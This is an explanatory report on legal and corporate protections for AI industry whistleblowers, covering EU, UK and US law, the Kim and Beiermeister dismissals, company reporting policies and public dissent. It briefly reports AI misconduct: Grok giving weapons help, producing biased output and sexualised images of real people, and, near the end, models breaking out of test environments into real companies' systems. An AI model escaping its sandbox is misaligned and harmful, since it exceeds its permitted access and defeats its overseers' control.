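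The directive also protects public disclosure, including to a journalist, which gives an engineer in Paris an option that her colleague in San Francisco lacks. She is protected if she has reported to the authorities and they have not taken appropriate action within the deadline, normally three months. She can go public at once, and still be protected, if she has reasonable grounds to believe that there is an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest, or that reporting to the authorities would lead to retaliation or achieve little. A model launch in ten days might meet the danger condition.

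British law covers suspension and dismissal under separate rules. The Employment Rights Act 1996 protects workers who reasonably believe that their disclosure is in the public interest and tends to show one of several kinds of wrongdoing. These include danger to anyone's health or safety, whether or not it breaks a law, so staff at Google DeepMind in London can warn about lawful risks. A dismissal is automatically unfair if the disclosure was the only or main reason for it. Anything less than dismissal comes under a rule against "detriment", which means treatment that a reasonable person could feel disadvantaged by. Suspension can qualify even on full pay.

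Under the detriment rule, the disclosure only has to have had more than a trivial influence on the employer, a test the Court of Appeal adopted in *Fecitt v NHS Manchester* (2011). If a tribunal found that a company had acted 70% because of leaked files and 30% because of a safety warning, a suspended researcher would win and a dismissed one would probably lose. But only dismissed workers can ask a tribunal, within seven days, for an order that keeps their contract and pay going until the hearing.

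### Listed companies

The United States has no general federal whistleblower law for private employers. As Sayidali and colleagues explain, Congress has protected particular kinds of reports in particular industries, often after a disaster, and these laws don't cover most warnings about AI.

Securities law is the nearest fit. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 forbids listed companies to "discharge, demote, suspend, threaten, harass" or otherwise discriminate against employees who report what they reasonably believe to be fraud or a breach of securities rules. Bloomberg Government's *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows* notes that this can cover staff of listed companies with AI products. Alphabet's employees have long had this protection, and Anthropic and SpaceX, which owns xAI, are now listed too.

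A safety engineer has difficulty showing that a danger also involves fraud. If her company's prospectus tells investors that it tests every model for biological risk before release, and she knows that it skipped the test, she can reasonably argue that it has misled them. If the prospectus warns in general terms that the models may cause serious harm, as such documents usually do, her argument is much weaker. A frank list of risks therefore protects the company against claims by shareholders and also makes it harder for staff to claim whistleblower protection.

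Where the act applies, it protects reports to supervisors, federal agencies and any member of Congress, which resolves the uncertain line in the table. In *Murray v. UBS* (2024), the Supreme Court held that employees must prove that their report contributed to the employer's decision, but not that the employer meant to retaliate. They must complain to the Department of Labor within 180 days. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 offers double back pay, but only to people who have reported to the Securities and Exchange Commission. OpenAI whistleblowers took their complaint about exit agreements to the commission in 2024.

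### Google's dismissals over a cloud contract, 2024

The federal National Labor Relations Act of 1935 also gives most private-sector employees, unionized or not, the right to engage in "concerted activities" for mutual aid or protection. Employees do not have to report a violation to be protected.

On 16 April employees held sit-ins at Google's offices in New York and in Sunnyvale, California, where they occupied the office of the head of its cloud business. They wanted the company to give up Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion contract under which Google and Amazon supply cloud computing and AI services to the Israeli government. After some hours the police arrested nine people. Google put protesters on administrative leave and cut off their access, and the next day it dismissed 28 employees. The group that organised the protest said the number dismissed had reached about 50 within a week.

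The organisers said some of those dismissed had only been standing nearby. Google replied that it had confirmed every one of them was personally involved in disruptive activity, which included blocking colleagues from their workplace. For some people, suspension lasted about a day and was in effect the first step of dismissal, with little time for an investigation that could have changed the outcome.

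Dismissed workers took the case to the National Labor Relations Board, the agency that enforces the 1935 act. They had clearly acted together, but their protest also had to concern their interests as employees, and a customer's use of a product is only loosely related to pay or working conditions. They could argue that they did not want to do work they considered complicit in war, which is partly a complaint about the job. The sit-in itself was a bigger obstacle. Since *NLRB v. Fansteel* (1939), about strikers who seized two factory buildings, employers have been able to dismiss people who occupy the workplace and refuse to leave. A petition with the same demand would have been much safer legally.

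Another old case is more troublesome for AI staff. During a pay dispute, technicians at a North Carolina television station handed out leaflets that attacked the quality of its programmes but did not mention the dispute. In 1953 the Supreme Court upheld their dismissal for disloyalty. An open letter that only calls the company's model dangerous looks rather like those leaflets. The "Right to Warn" letter was in a better position because its first demand concerned gag clauses and vested pay, which are terms of employment. Staff who want the act's protection have reason to connect their fears about the product to how the company treats the people who build it.

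The act treats suspension and dismissal alike. The board can order reinstatement and back pay after either, unless the employer acted "for cause". But the act excludes supervisors, so it probably would not have protected Gebru and Mitchell, who ran a team.

### The AI Whistleblower Protection Act

Six US senators, three from each party, introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) on 15 May 2025. The lead sponsor was Charles Grassley, who had questioned OpenAI about its exit agreements. The bill went to the Senate's labour committee. In June 2026 Grassley and the Democrat Chris Coons proposed nearly the same text as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. In August Sayidali and colleagues considered the amendment the proposal's best chance of a vote. They also noted whistleblower protections in the draft Great American AI Act, a broader bill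 with support in both parties. In September Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills, according to *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

The bill before the U.S. Congress would protect current and former employees and contractors who report an AI security vulnerability or an "AI violation", which covers breaches of federal law and "any failure to appropriately respond to a substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security. Workers could report to a supervisor, a regulator, law enforcement or Congress. An employer could not "discharge, demote, suspend, threaten, blacklist, harass" or otherwise discriminate against them for reporting. Workers who faced retaliation could complain to the Department of Labor and then sue for reinstatement, double back pay and damages, according to Princeton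 CITP's *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers*. No employment contract could waive these rights or force the dispute into private arbitration.

The bill would settle the question about Congress for the San Francisco engineer. It would help her colleagues more, because it does not require them to work on safety and sets no threshold of 50 casualties or $1 billion. It would not change the position of the evaluator or the journalist.

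Supporters argue mainly that outsiders cannot see what companies can. In a statement from the Office of Senator Coons (2025), Coons said he had long worried about how much more technology companies know about the harms of their products than regulators, researchers and the public do. Sayidali and colleagues add that federal employees have been protected under the phrase "substantial and specific danger" for decades, and that courts have not required a catastrophe before someone may speak.

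Employers still have fair objections. The word "appropriately" lets a jury second-guess engineering decisions. Suppose the engineer wants to delay a launch by two months, and her managers read her report and delay it by two weeks. Many reasonable people would call that appropriate, but she could reasonably disagree. Members of a safety team disagree about danger every day, so nearly all of them would soon have made a protected disclosure, and a manager who needed to dismiss a weak performer would have to expect a lawsuit. A company might respond by telling fewer people about its test results.

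Experience under section 1102.5 suggests that employers can cope with this. Lawson's managers could point to sales figures and evaluations, and a company that keeps honest records of poor performance can use them to meet its burden of proof. The bill also protects disclosure only to people inside the company and to the government, not to the public. The risk that companies will restrict who sees test results is more serious, because such a restriction is easy to justify as security and hard for a court to detect.

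Other critics think the bill is too weak. AIWI wants judges to be able to issue orders as soon as there is reasonable cause to suspect retaliation, as they can under SB 53, and an explicit ban on agreements that discourage reporting. It also proposes protecting public disclosure when other channels have failed or would be futile, or when the danger is serious and imminent. That would bring American law close to the European directive. It would also give companies a reason to answer warnings promptly, because an employee's legal right to go to the press would grow stronger the longer a report went unanswered.

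## Two dismissals with disputed reasons: Devin Kim at xAI and Ryan Beiermeister at OpenAI

Disputes over a dismissal are usually about the employer's real reason, which outsiders rarely learn. xAI dismissed Devin Kim, an engineer who worked on the safety of its chatbot Grok, in September 2025. OpenAI dismissed Ryan Beiermeister, its vice-president of product policy, in January 2026. Both had objected to how their employers handled risks to users. Kim says xAI dismissed him for objecting. OpenAI said it dismissed Beiermeister for sex discrimination against a male colleague, which she denies.

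### Kim's account

Most of what is known about Kim's case comes from the lawsuit he filed on 9 June 2026 (Sanford Heisler Sharp McKnight, *Complaint Kim v. xAI and SpaceX*, 2026). The complaint gives only his side, and no court has tested its claims.

Kim joined xAI in April 2024, when it had about 30 employees, and says he lived in the office for the first four months. He built the platform through which thousands of workers later collected training data for Grok. In December 2024 xAI promoted him to lead its research tools, and he began reporting to Jimmy Ba, one of the company's founders. He says he then made a series of warnings:

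| Date | Alleged warning | Recipient |
|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | xAI gave safety too few resources | Ba and Dan Hendrycks, xAI's safety adviser |
| January 2025 | Grok could give usable help with bombs or biological weapons | Hendrycks and Ba |
| From June 2025 | Grok treated racial groups differently | Ba |
| July 2025 | Grok needed stronger tests for biological risk, and training to refuse dangerous questions | The leader of a research team |
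| August 2025 | A written report on discrimination by the model | The legal department, with a copy to Ba |
| 12 September 2025 | An update on the same project | Elon Musk |

Ba allegedly answered such concerns by saying that "AI safety is useless". Kim also says that in August 2025 Ba misdescribed a coding model to avoid tests required by EU rules, and that Musk had to intervene.

In July 2025 Grok praised Hitler on X, Musk's social network, and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI blamed faulty code, but Kim blames clumsy instructions meant to correct a bias in the model. He moved to the safety team full-time after the incident.

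Kim and Hendrycks planned to demonstrate their findings in the week of 15 September. That Monday evening, Kim says, Ba took him to an interview room, told him the safety project was "not working out" and suggested that they part ways. Kim phoned Hendrycks, who objected. Ba had Kim end the call and told him he was fired. Someone from human resources took Kim's laptop and walked him out. Kim wrote to Musk that night asking for his job back, but got no reply.

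### The lawsuit and xAI's response

Two of Kim's five legal claims are for retaliation under the California Labor Code. The others are for dismissal in violation of public policy, unfair competition, and breach of the duty of good faith. In the last, he says xAI dismissed him partly to stop his shares from vesting. He wants damages, including punitive damages, but not reinstatement.

California's AI whistleblower law was not yet in force when Ba dismissed him, so Kim has to show that he reasonably believed he was reporting a breach of some other law. His lawyers suggest several, including a federal ban on teaching people to make explosives or weapons of mass destruction. That ban applies when the teacher knows that the learner intends violence, and xAI can answer that it seldom knows what a user intends. Another is a California statute under which nobody "should be discriminated against"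 in the design of AI systems, but this is closer to a statement of policy than a prohibition. Consumer law may be more promising. If xAI told customers that Grok was fair and accurate while Kim, one of its engineers, was reporting the opposite, he had some reason to think it was misleading them.

If any of his reports to Ba and Musk qualifies, California's 90-day presumption of retaliation should help him in court.

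xAI has apparently given no public reason for the dismissal. Neither the company nor SpaceX, its owner, immediately responded to questions about the lawsuit, according to The Star's *Former xAI staffer says he was fired for questioning Grok safety*, and nor did Ba, who had left xAI in February. In October the New York City Council had to issue a subpoena before the company would send a witness to a hearing on AI safety. Its government affairs manager, Gabriela Castillo Madrid, testified under oath that she was unaware of Kim's dismissal and his allegations, as reported in BKReader's *NYC Council Holds Follow-Up AI Safety Hearing on SpaceXAI*. Julie Menin, the council's speaker, told reporters that she believed the witness was lying, according to Kang (2026), in *xAI Safety*.

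A government affairs manager may well not know why an engineer left. It is harder to believe that she had never heard of Kim's allegations, since the lawsuit had been in the news for four months and he testified at the same hearing. Even if she had heard of them, her answer would be no evidence of Ba's reasons. The case was apparently still pending in early December 2026, with no reported ruling.

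### Beiermeister and "adult mode"

Most of what is publicly known about Beiermeister's dismissal comes from a Wall Street Journal story of 10 February 2026, which relied partly on anonymous sources. In October 2025, Altman announced that OpenAI would relax some of ChatGPT's restrictions and let "verified adults" have erotic conversations with it, according to The American Bazaar. Beiermeister opposed this "adult mode". She also raised concerns about OpenAI's safeguards against child exploitation, according to Tech Brew's *One exit after another*.

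OpenAI dismissed Beiermeister in early January, after a male colleague accused her of sex discrimination. The company said the decision was unrelated to any issue she had raised, TechSpot reported. She called the allegation "absolutely false" in a statement quoted in Gizmodo's *OpenAI Safety VP Reportedly Fired for Sexual Discrimination Against Her Male Colleague*.

Landymore reports in *OpenAI Fires Top Safety Exec Who Opposed ChatGPT's "Adult Mode"* that Beiermeister's dismissal followed a leave of absence. It is not clear whether she asked for the leave or OpenAI imposed it. If OpenAI imposed it while investigating the complaint, she was in effect suspended first, as Mitchell and Lemoine were at Google. If she took it for her own reasons, she was dismissed without a suspension, as Kim was.

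Beiermeister and OpenAI do not necessarily contradict each other. If an employer investigates an accusation and honestly but wrongly believes it, the employer has made a mistake, possibly a serious one, but has not used a pretext. The accusation could also be true, and OpenAI could still have dismissed her over something it would have forgiven in an executive who supported adult mode. Whether she discriminated is therefore a separate question from why OpenAI dismissed her, and flat denials from both sides settle neither.

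OpenAI also had little legal need to invent a reason. California lets a company dismiss a policy executive for opposing a lawful product, and many people would think it fair to want someone in that job who will carry out the chief executive's plans. Reporting Beiermeister's concerns about child exploitation could be a protected disclosure, however, because sexual images of children are illegal. OpenAI might also have wanted a pretext to protect its reputation, since dismissing someone for opposing erotica would be embarrassing. But a knowingly false accusation of discrimination would also be risky, because she could sue for defamation.

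The colleague has rights too, and OpenAI would have been wrong to ignore his complaint just because it was against a critic of the company.

### Evidence that would help

Employers rarely admit to retaliation, so courts and outsiders have to infer it from circumstances.

| Evidence | Suggests a pretext | Suggests a genuine reason |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | The dismissal closely follows an unusual warning | The disciplinary process began before the warning |
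| Earlier reviews | Managers praised the work until the employee objected | Managers had already recorded the same failing |
| Comparable staff | Colleagues who did the same but raised no concerns kept their jobs | The company dismissed them too |
| Written reasons | There are none, or they change | Managers recorded them at the time and kept to them |
| Who decided | The person whom the employee had criticised | Someone with no part in the dispute, after an investigation |

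A dismissal soon after an employee raises a concern is weak evidence of retaliation if raising concerns is the employee's job, though the timing is usually the first thing outsiders notice. Suppose, with invented figures, that one engineer raises concerns in nine months out of ten and another does so once in three years. If their employers dismiss them for unrelated reasons, the dismissal will fall within a month of a concern about 90% of the time for the first engineer and about 3% of the time for the second. Assume also that retaliation always comes within a month, and that retaliation and an unrelated reason seem equally likely at the outset. A dismissal within a month of a concern then makes the chance of retaliation 53% for the first engineer and 97% for the second.

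By the summer of 2025 Kim resembled the first engineer, since he says he raised concerns repeatedly from June onwards. The planned demonstration is stronger evidence than the warnings, because it was a single event that his dismissal prevented him from attending. It matters only if Ba knew about it, which Kim's lawyers imply without explaining how he knew. In Beiermeister's case, the dates of her objections and the colleague's complaint would be more useful than the date of her dismissal. If he complained before she criticised adult mode, pretext would look much less likely.

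Kim's promotion nine months before his dismissal counts in his favour, but xAI promoted him for building research tools, and Ba's stated complaint was about a safety project Kim began later. Good reviews of that project would be stronger evidence, and Kim says Hendrycks, who worked on it with him, saw no basis for the dismissal. Neither xAI nor OpenAI has published anything like the sales figures and evaluations in the *Lawson* case.

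xAI's treatment of Kim's colleagues is ambiguous. According to the complaint, Hendrycks and others made many of the same criticisms to Ba, and Kim does not allege that Ba dismissed any of them. xAI could argue that this shows it tolerated criticism. Kim could answer that Hendrycks was an adviser and harder to punish, and that most of the safety team left after Kim's dismissal. At OpenAI, the relevant comparison is with other executives whom colleagues have accused of discrimination, and only the company knows how it treated them.

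Kim has potentially strong evidence about the reasons he was given, but much of it is second-hand. He says Hendrycks told him that Ba kept changing the explanation when Hendrycks and Ba argued about it that night. Honest managers can mention several faults in an argument, but it is suspicious if they abandon a reason as soon as someone challenges it. Hendrycks will be an important witness, and xAI will probably question his independence because he co-founded the Center for AI Safety, the nonprofit where Kim is now president. The lawyers wrote in their introduction that Ba "made and rescinded a series of false accusations" at the meeting, but their detailed account of it contains only the remark that the project was not working out. OpenAI appears to have given Beiermeister and the press the same reason, which helps its case a little, though a company can repeat a false reason consistently.

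If Kim's account is accurate, the most damaging evidence against xAI concerns who decided to dismiss him. Ba, whom Kim had accused of neglecting safety, dismissed him, apparently without an investigation first. Three days before the dismissal, Kim says, Musk told him that Ba could not name a single rubric, or scoring guide, that xAI used to evaluate its models. Ba may therefore have had a more personal motive for getting rid of Kim, who could embarrass him in front of Musk. Kim's lawyers also cite saving money on shares as a motive. None of these motives excludes the others, and a jury might find it hard to tell whether Ba was annoyed by the warnings themselves or by Musk hearing them.

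The public does not know who made the decision at OpenAI. An outside investigator's report, or a decision by someone with no stake in adult mode, would make the company's account considerably more credible.

### Being right about the product

Kim's lawyers call his concerns "remarkably prescient" because, months after his dismissal, people used Grok to make sexual images of real people, including minors, without their consent. The specific warnings in the complaint were about bias and weapons. The images relate more closely to his general objection, made in December 2024 after the release of Grok's image generator, that xAI gave safety too few resources. Kim told the New York council that only three of about 200 technical employees had worked on safety training during his time at xAI, BKReader reported.

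Even a precise prediction would be poor evidence of why Ba dismissed Kim, since a manager can dismiss someone who is right about Grok for unrelated reasons. Such a prediction would help Kim show that his beliefs were reasonable, and it is relevant to how his dismissal may have harmed users. xAI said in January 2026 that it had disabled sexualised images of real people. At the hearing nine months later, Menin showed that Grok could produce such an image of her within seconds. A larger safety team might have fixed this, but nobody has shown that Kim would have done so if he had stayed.

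### How the disputes became public

Kim's dispute became public through his lawsuit after almost nine months, while Beiermeister's became public after about five weeks through a newspaper report that cited anonymous sources.

Kim's long silence counts somewhat against the expectation that dismissed employees speak soon. At first he may have hoped to return, since he asked Musk to reinstate him the same night. Later he was preparing a legal claim, and a lawyer would normally advise a client not to give interviews at that stage. It is not public whether he still held shares whose value he might have wanted to protect. Waiting also brought his complaint about Grok more attention, because he filed three days before the planned date of SpaceX's share offering, when investors around the world were deciding whether to buy. Reuters' *Musk's xAI accused of illegally firing engineer who raised safety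 concerns* (2026) described the offering as the largest ever.

Making an accusation in a lawsuit is also safer than making it in an interview. California law protects statements in court papers from defamation claims, so Kim could quote what Ba had allegedly told him in private with little fear that Ba would sue him. If the case proceeds, Kim's lawyers can question Ba under oath and demand his messages, which may produce most of the evidence that outsiders now lack. But xAI could settle first, or ask for private arbitration if Kim's contract provides for it, and the public might then never see that evidence.

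Beiermeister has said little in public beyond denying the accusation. Anonymous sources told the Journal about her criticism of adult mode, which made the timing of her dismissal look suspicious. Because they were anonymous, readers could not judge whether they were colleagues worried about children's safety, allies defending her reputation or both. OpenAI could not easily answer them in detail without exposing the man who had complained.

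## Dissent without punishment: reporting channels, open letters and a resignation from Anthropic

Devin Kim says he took his warnings about Grok to his manager, the legal department and finally Elon Musk, and that the manager he had criticised dismissed him three days later. A reporting channel is supposed to let someone other than the criticised manager investigate such a complaint before anyone decides about the employee's job. California now requires large AI developers to run one. Some companies have also let staff criticise the industry in public without apparent penalty.

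### OpenAI's policy of January 2026

OpenAI first published its policy for internal reports in October 2024, after the scandal over its exit agreements, and replaced it with a longer version on 12 January 2026. Under the new policy, OpenAI (2026) accepts reports from employees, interns, contractors and anyone else who provides services to the company. It mentions former employees only in its terms for the EU, where the law protects them.

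OpenAI handles reports of misconduct differently from reports of "AI safety concerns". Misconduct is a breach of the law or of company policy, or a danger in the workplace. An AI safety concern is any good-faith worry that OpenAI's technology could harm customers, other people or society, even if nobody has broken a rule. The compliance department, which manages the anonymous hotline, is involved in both kinds of report.

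| | Misconduct | AI safety concern |
|---|---|---|
| Example | Someone deliberately skips a required safety test | A model has a dangerous ability that its safeguards fail to stop |
| Whom to tell | A manager, human resources, Compliance, lawyers, security staff or the hotline | Colleagues in normal discussion, or Compliance or the hotline at any time |
| Who looks into it | Usually Compliance, Employee Relations or a security team | Compliance, with experts on the subject |
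| Possible result | Discipline or a change of policy | No further action, or referral to senior leaders, an internal safety group or a board committee |
| Timetable | A reply within two business days and an update within 30 days, in normal cases | No deadline, but Compliance reports when the review is over |

When an employee raises a safety concern, Compliance checks whether the right people made the decision with enough information, not whether the model is safe. OpenAI states that this is not a formal investigation and that some employees may remain dissatisfied. There is a reasonable case for the arrangement, since compliance officers know less about biological weapons than the researchers who disagree about them. But if an employee thinks that well-informed executives are taking too great a risk, the process may leave that objection unresolved.

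The lack of a deadline for answering safety concerns could matter too. Suppose the engineer discovers a biological weapons risk ten days before launch. If a manager deliberately skipped a required test, she can report misconduct and expect a reply within two business days. If the company broke no rule, she has only a safety concern, and the model may be on sale before Compliance finishes its review. OpenAI therefore makes its firmest promises in the case where the law already protects her best.

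OpenAI promises not to retaliate against anyone who reasonably believes that misconduct may have occurred or that a safety concern needs more attention. It defines retaliation as "any adverse action", with examples including dismissal, demotion and deliberate isolation. Suspension is not listed, though it would normally count as adverse. The definition excludes "honest feedback or performance management", so a company and an employee could still disagree about whether performance management was a pretext for retaliation.

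Staff may also report to outside authorities without telling the company first. In 2024, whistleblowers had alleged that OpenAI's agreements required staff to get its consent before doing so. By including Congress in the list of authorities, OpenAI makes its staff a promise on a point that California law leaves unclear. The list does not include journalists or third-party evaluators, and the policy treats unauthorised disclosure to third parties as misconduct. When OpenAI (2026) announced the revision, it said staff still could not reveal trade secrets except in legally protected disclosures, and cited national security. A researcher who tells an evaluator too much could therefore be reported through the same hotline.

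OpenAI acknowledges that the law in the EU may protect disclosure to the media in limited circumstances, for example if the authorities have failed to act in time.

### Eight recommendations out of thirteen

The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit that supports people inside AI companies, had reviewed the 2024 policy with lawyers and academics and sent OpenAI 13 recommendations. AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) found that the new version wholly or partly met eight of them, including three of the five that AIWI considered critical. OpenAI said it had begun the revision before it received the feedback, so it is unclear how much the recommendations influenced the new version.

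The three critical improvements were a larger role for Compliance, a separate category for safety concerns, and deadlines for replying to reports. AIWI regarded the first two as only partial solutions. It had objected to the 2024 policy because company lawyers ran the process, and it still could not tell how independent Compliance was of the lawyers and executives. AIWI credited OpenAI for the deadlines but did not mention that they apply only to reports of misconduct.

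OpenAI has still not made its promise against retaliation legally binding, which matters because most of its staff work at will. Employees who disagree with the outcome of a report cannot appeal it or go directly to the board's safety committee. The company promises only in its EU terms to ask for consent before revealing who made a report. It does not publish how many reports it receives or what happens to the people who make them.

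AIWI also found that OpenAI's policy doesn't mention several duties under California's SB 53, such as monthly updates to the employee, quarterly reports to directors and a separate process for complaints about senior leaders. OpenAI may do all of this anyway. It seems to go further than the law in one respect, because it lets everyone use its hotline. The Institute for Law & AI notes that the law gives only a select group of employees a right to the anonymous channel.

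A policy like this might have helped Kim a little. He could have reported Ba to someone outside Ba's chain of command, and a record of the report would have made the timing of his dismissal easier to judge. The policy would not have stopped Ba from dismissing Kim three days after he went to Musk.

Staff have to trust a channel before they will use it. One respondent to an anonymous AIWI survey, quoted in AIWI's *AI Companies*, expected official reports to bring "subtle, indirect consequences rather than overt retaliation like termination". The fear is reasonable, because a manager can leave someone out of meetings without giving a reason, though people who answer a survey from a whistleblowers' group are probably more distrustful than their colleagues. OpenAI says it may contact employees 30 to 45 days after an investigation into certain matters, including retaliation, to ask whether they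 have had trouble, but subtle consequences such as a poor annual review could easily come later.

### Anthropic's narrower policy

In December 2025, Anthropic became the second major AI developer to publish a whistleblowing policy, and the first to do so without pressure from a regulator or a scandal, according to AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025). The policy covers only suspected breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's safety framework. Anthropic handles other misconduct under policies that were not public when AIWI wrote its assessment.

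Reports go to the Responsible Scaling Officer, a post then held by Jared Kaplan, one of Anthropic's founders. Reports about him go to the company's president. Kaplan presumably understands the framework better than any compliance officer would, but he is also responsible for it and has a large personal interest in Anthropic's success. An employee who thinks the founders have agreed to bend a rule would have to report one founder to another.

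OpenAI's staff can raise any danger from its technology, whether or not the company promised to prevent it. Under Anthropic's published policy, a report has to concern the framework, so staff lose protection whenever the company removes a commitment. For example, if the company dropped its commitment to pause development, an employee who thought it should pause would have no breach to report. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) criticised Anthropic for weakening that commitment.

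Unlike OpenAI, Anthropic promised to monitor compliance with its policy through internal and external reviews. AIWI thought this could make Anthropic the first AI company to publish regular figures on how its reporting channel works. Anthropic had already shared some figures informally in a review with the evaluator METR.

### What the other developers publish

No other major developer had published a full policy by June 2026, when the Future of Life Institute stopped collecting evidence for its index. The institute also scored the quality of nine companies' policies from 0 to 10, using 29 criteria and counting companies' survey answers as evidence.

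| Developer | What outsiders can read | Quality score |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A policy on breaches of its safety framework | 5.7 |
| Google DeepMind | Google's general code of conduct | 5.6 |
| OpenAI | A full policy | 5.4 |
| Meta | A code of conduct and a harassment policy | 4.7 |
| xAI | A brief statement that staff have protections | 1.0 |
| Alibaba Cloud | A general code of ethics | 0.5 |
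| Mistral | A brief statement that a policy exists | 0.5 |
| DeepSeek and Z.ai | Nothing found | 0.0 |

The small differences at the top of the table mean little, but the gap between the first four companies and the rest is much more reliable. The index gave OpenAI no points for anonymous two-way communication, although the company's policy describes a hotline that lets investigators write back to an anonymous employee. Full marks for that item would raise OpenAI's average from 5.4 to about 5.6. The index also gave OpenAI 10 out of 10 for a separate channel for complaints about senior executives, although AIWI could not find such a channel in the policy.

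Google's score depends heavily on its survey answers. It received full marks for protecting employees who go to the media responsibly after other channels have failed, while OpenAI got 5 and Anthropic 0. A Google engineer deciding whether to call a reporter would want to read the exact wording of that protection.

Meta's practice also differs from its policy. The index called the policy's scores reasonable but "undermined by active enforcement of a non-disparagement agreement". After Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former director of public policy at Facebook, published a critical memoir, Meta used an arbitration clause to stop her promoting it. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* describes her on stage in London, pointedly sealing her lips whenever the conversation turned to Facebook.

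Publishing a whistleblowing policy gives away no trade secrets and costs almost nothing, but some companies have resisted. When AIWI campaigned for AI developers to publish theirs, one sent it a cease-and-desist letter. AIWI's founder, Karl Koch, declined to name the company because he was still trying to work with it. The Information reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and others had also lobbied against laws with whistleblower protections, arguing that these could expose trade secrets. Anthropic later supported SB 53, whose protections are narrower than those in the bill California's governor vetoed the year before.

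### A letter that the executives signed

On 28 July 2026, 1,134 employees of AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They warned that AI might soon automate AI research, and that its capabilities could then grow faster than people's ability to understand or control them. They asked the US government to back international work on technical and political ways to "deliberately pace" such automation. The signatories wanted the option of a pause in case it became necessary, but the letter did not call for one, as Stan (2026) pointed out in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*. The number of signatories later rose to 1,171, and to more than 1,300 by September.

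Thirteen people signed the "Right to Warn" letter in 2024, and the four who still worked at OpenAI did so anonymously. Two years later, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta signed *Pacing the Frontier*. Stan reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had officially endorsed it.

The difference does not prove that dissent had become safe. The earlier group criticised its employers over contracts and secrecy and demanded that they change, whereas the 2026 letter blamed competition between companies and countries and asked the government to help. An employee who signs a statement that her chief executive has also signed is not dissenting from her employer. At Anthropic and OpenAI, calling the letter foolish might even have taken more courage than signing it.

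Some signatories went further in personal comments below the letter. Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote that the world was "locked in a deadly race towards an intelligence explosion". He did not single out OpenAI, which is one of the leading competitors in that race. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wanted developers to start designing ways to coordinate before the government got involved, and thought the letter would help establish common knowledge that coordination might be needed. Employees who privately worry about the speed of development can now see that more than a thousand others, including their bosses, worry too, which makes it easier to raise the subject at work.

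William Saunders and Daniel Ziegler, two former OpenAI employees who signed the 2024 letter, now work at Anthropic, according to AIWI. Employees who expect a competitor to hire them have less to fear from dismissal, but these are only two cases, and both people had left OpenAI before they signed.

### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon announced on X on 7 September 2026 that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years researching how to train AI models, first at OpenAI and then, for four months, at Anthropic. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, quoted him as saying that "neither company is acting responsibly". Coxon said OpenAI's staff had not fully absorbed what was at stake. He said Anthropic's staff had, but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they believed no competitor would be as careful.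 He urged other researchers to demand different conditions.

His shares in Anthropic would have begun to vest after six months. He told Axios (*Scoop*) that he had left two months too early to receive any and no longer had "anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation". He still held shares in OpenAI, so he had a financial interest in one of the companies he was criticising.

Coxon gave up the Anthropic shares by leaving, and would have lost them even if he had left quietly. He spoke as soon as he had resigned and, like a dismissed employee, mainly risked a lawsuit and his prospects in the industry by doing so. His sacrifice was to resign when he did. Suppose, with invented figures, that he had a $4 million grant that vested evenly over four years, with the first payment after six months. By waiting two more months, he could have published the same post and kept $500,000.

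*Anthropic insider’s viral resignation reaches congress* (The News International, 2026) reported that the post had more than 100 million views within days and that three senators with very different views on AI had backed the same bill. In *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026), a House Democrat called for Congress to "act with urgency". However, attempts to fast-track AI safety bills that month failed, and President Trump signed an agreement with the companies based on voluntary steps.

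### Two team leaders who stayed

Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (making AI systems act as people intend), backed Coxon in public. "Jacob is correct here," he wrote, and put the chance that AI would kill all humans within a decade at more than 10%. He added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning AI far more capable than people and was not clearly on track to get one.

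Samuel Marks, who heads another safety team at Anthropic, posted his own thread, saying he spoke only for himself. Nolan quoted his remark that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". Marks wrote that researchers had no reliable way to align AI systems, only methods that could "nudge" them towards better behaviour. He also mentioned recent cases in which models from several developers had broken out of test environments and into real companies' systems.

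Anthropic appears not to have disciplined the two men or publicly attacked Coxon. Within days of the resignation, Amodei, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk all agreed that AI development should slow down (Izaguirre, 2026, *AI industry insiders voice alarms to NYC council*). Coxon's post may have hastened these statements. It was not the only cause, since Amodei had signed the July letter and the break-ins had alarmed people across the industry.

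On 5 October Coxon told the New York City Council that he thought it "more likely than not that humanity loses control" of AI on the current path, and that this could end in human extinction. He also criticised the companies for working like start-ups that release a product first and fix it later. Alex Turner, formerly of Google DeepMind, and Daniel Kokotajlo were also listed as witnesses. According to Chen (2026), in *NYC Council hearing to put AI risks in the spotlight*, Anthropic sent Logan Graham, who heads the team that tests its models for dangerous abilities.

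Stan (2026) reported in *'More likely than not that humanity loses control'* that representatives of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta could not estimate the worst-case risk at the hearing. A month before the hearing, Hubinger had given an estimate on social media. Such estimates are very uncertain, and a company has good reasons not to adopt one employee's guess as its official position. But the council would have learned less about what Anthropic's senior researchers believed if the company's chosen witness had been the only one free to speak.

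### How much the tolerance proves

Coxon told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but he feared that pressure to race might lead it to cut corners in the future. He accused the company of taking part in a dangerous race, but he did not accuse it of breaking a promise or hiding a test result. Amodei and other Anthropic leaders had warned for years that AI could be catastrophic, so Coxon was mostly telling the public, more bluntly, what the company already said about itself.

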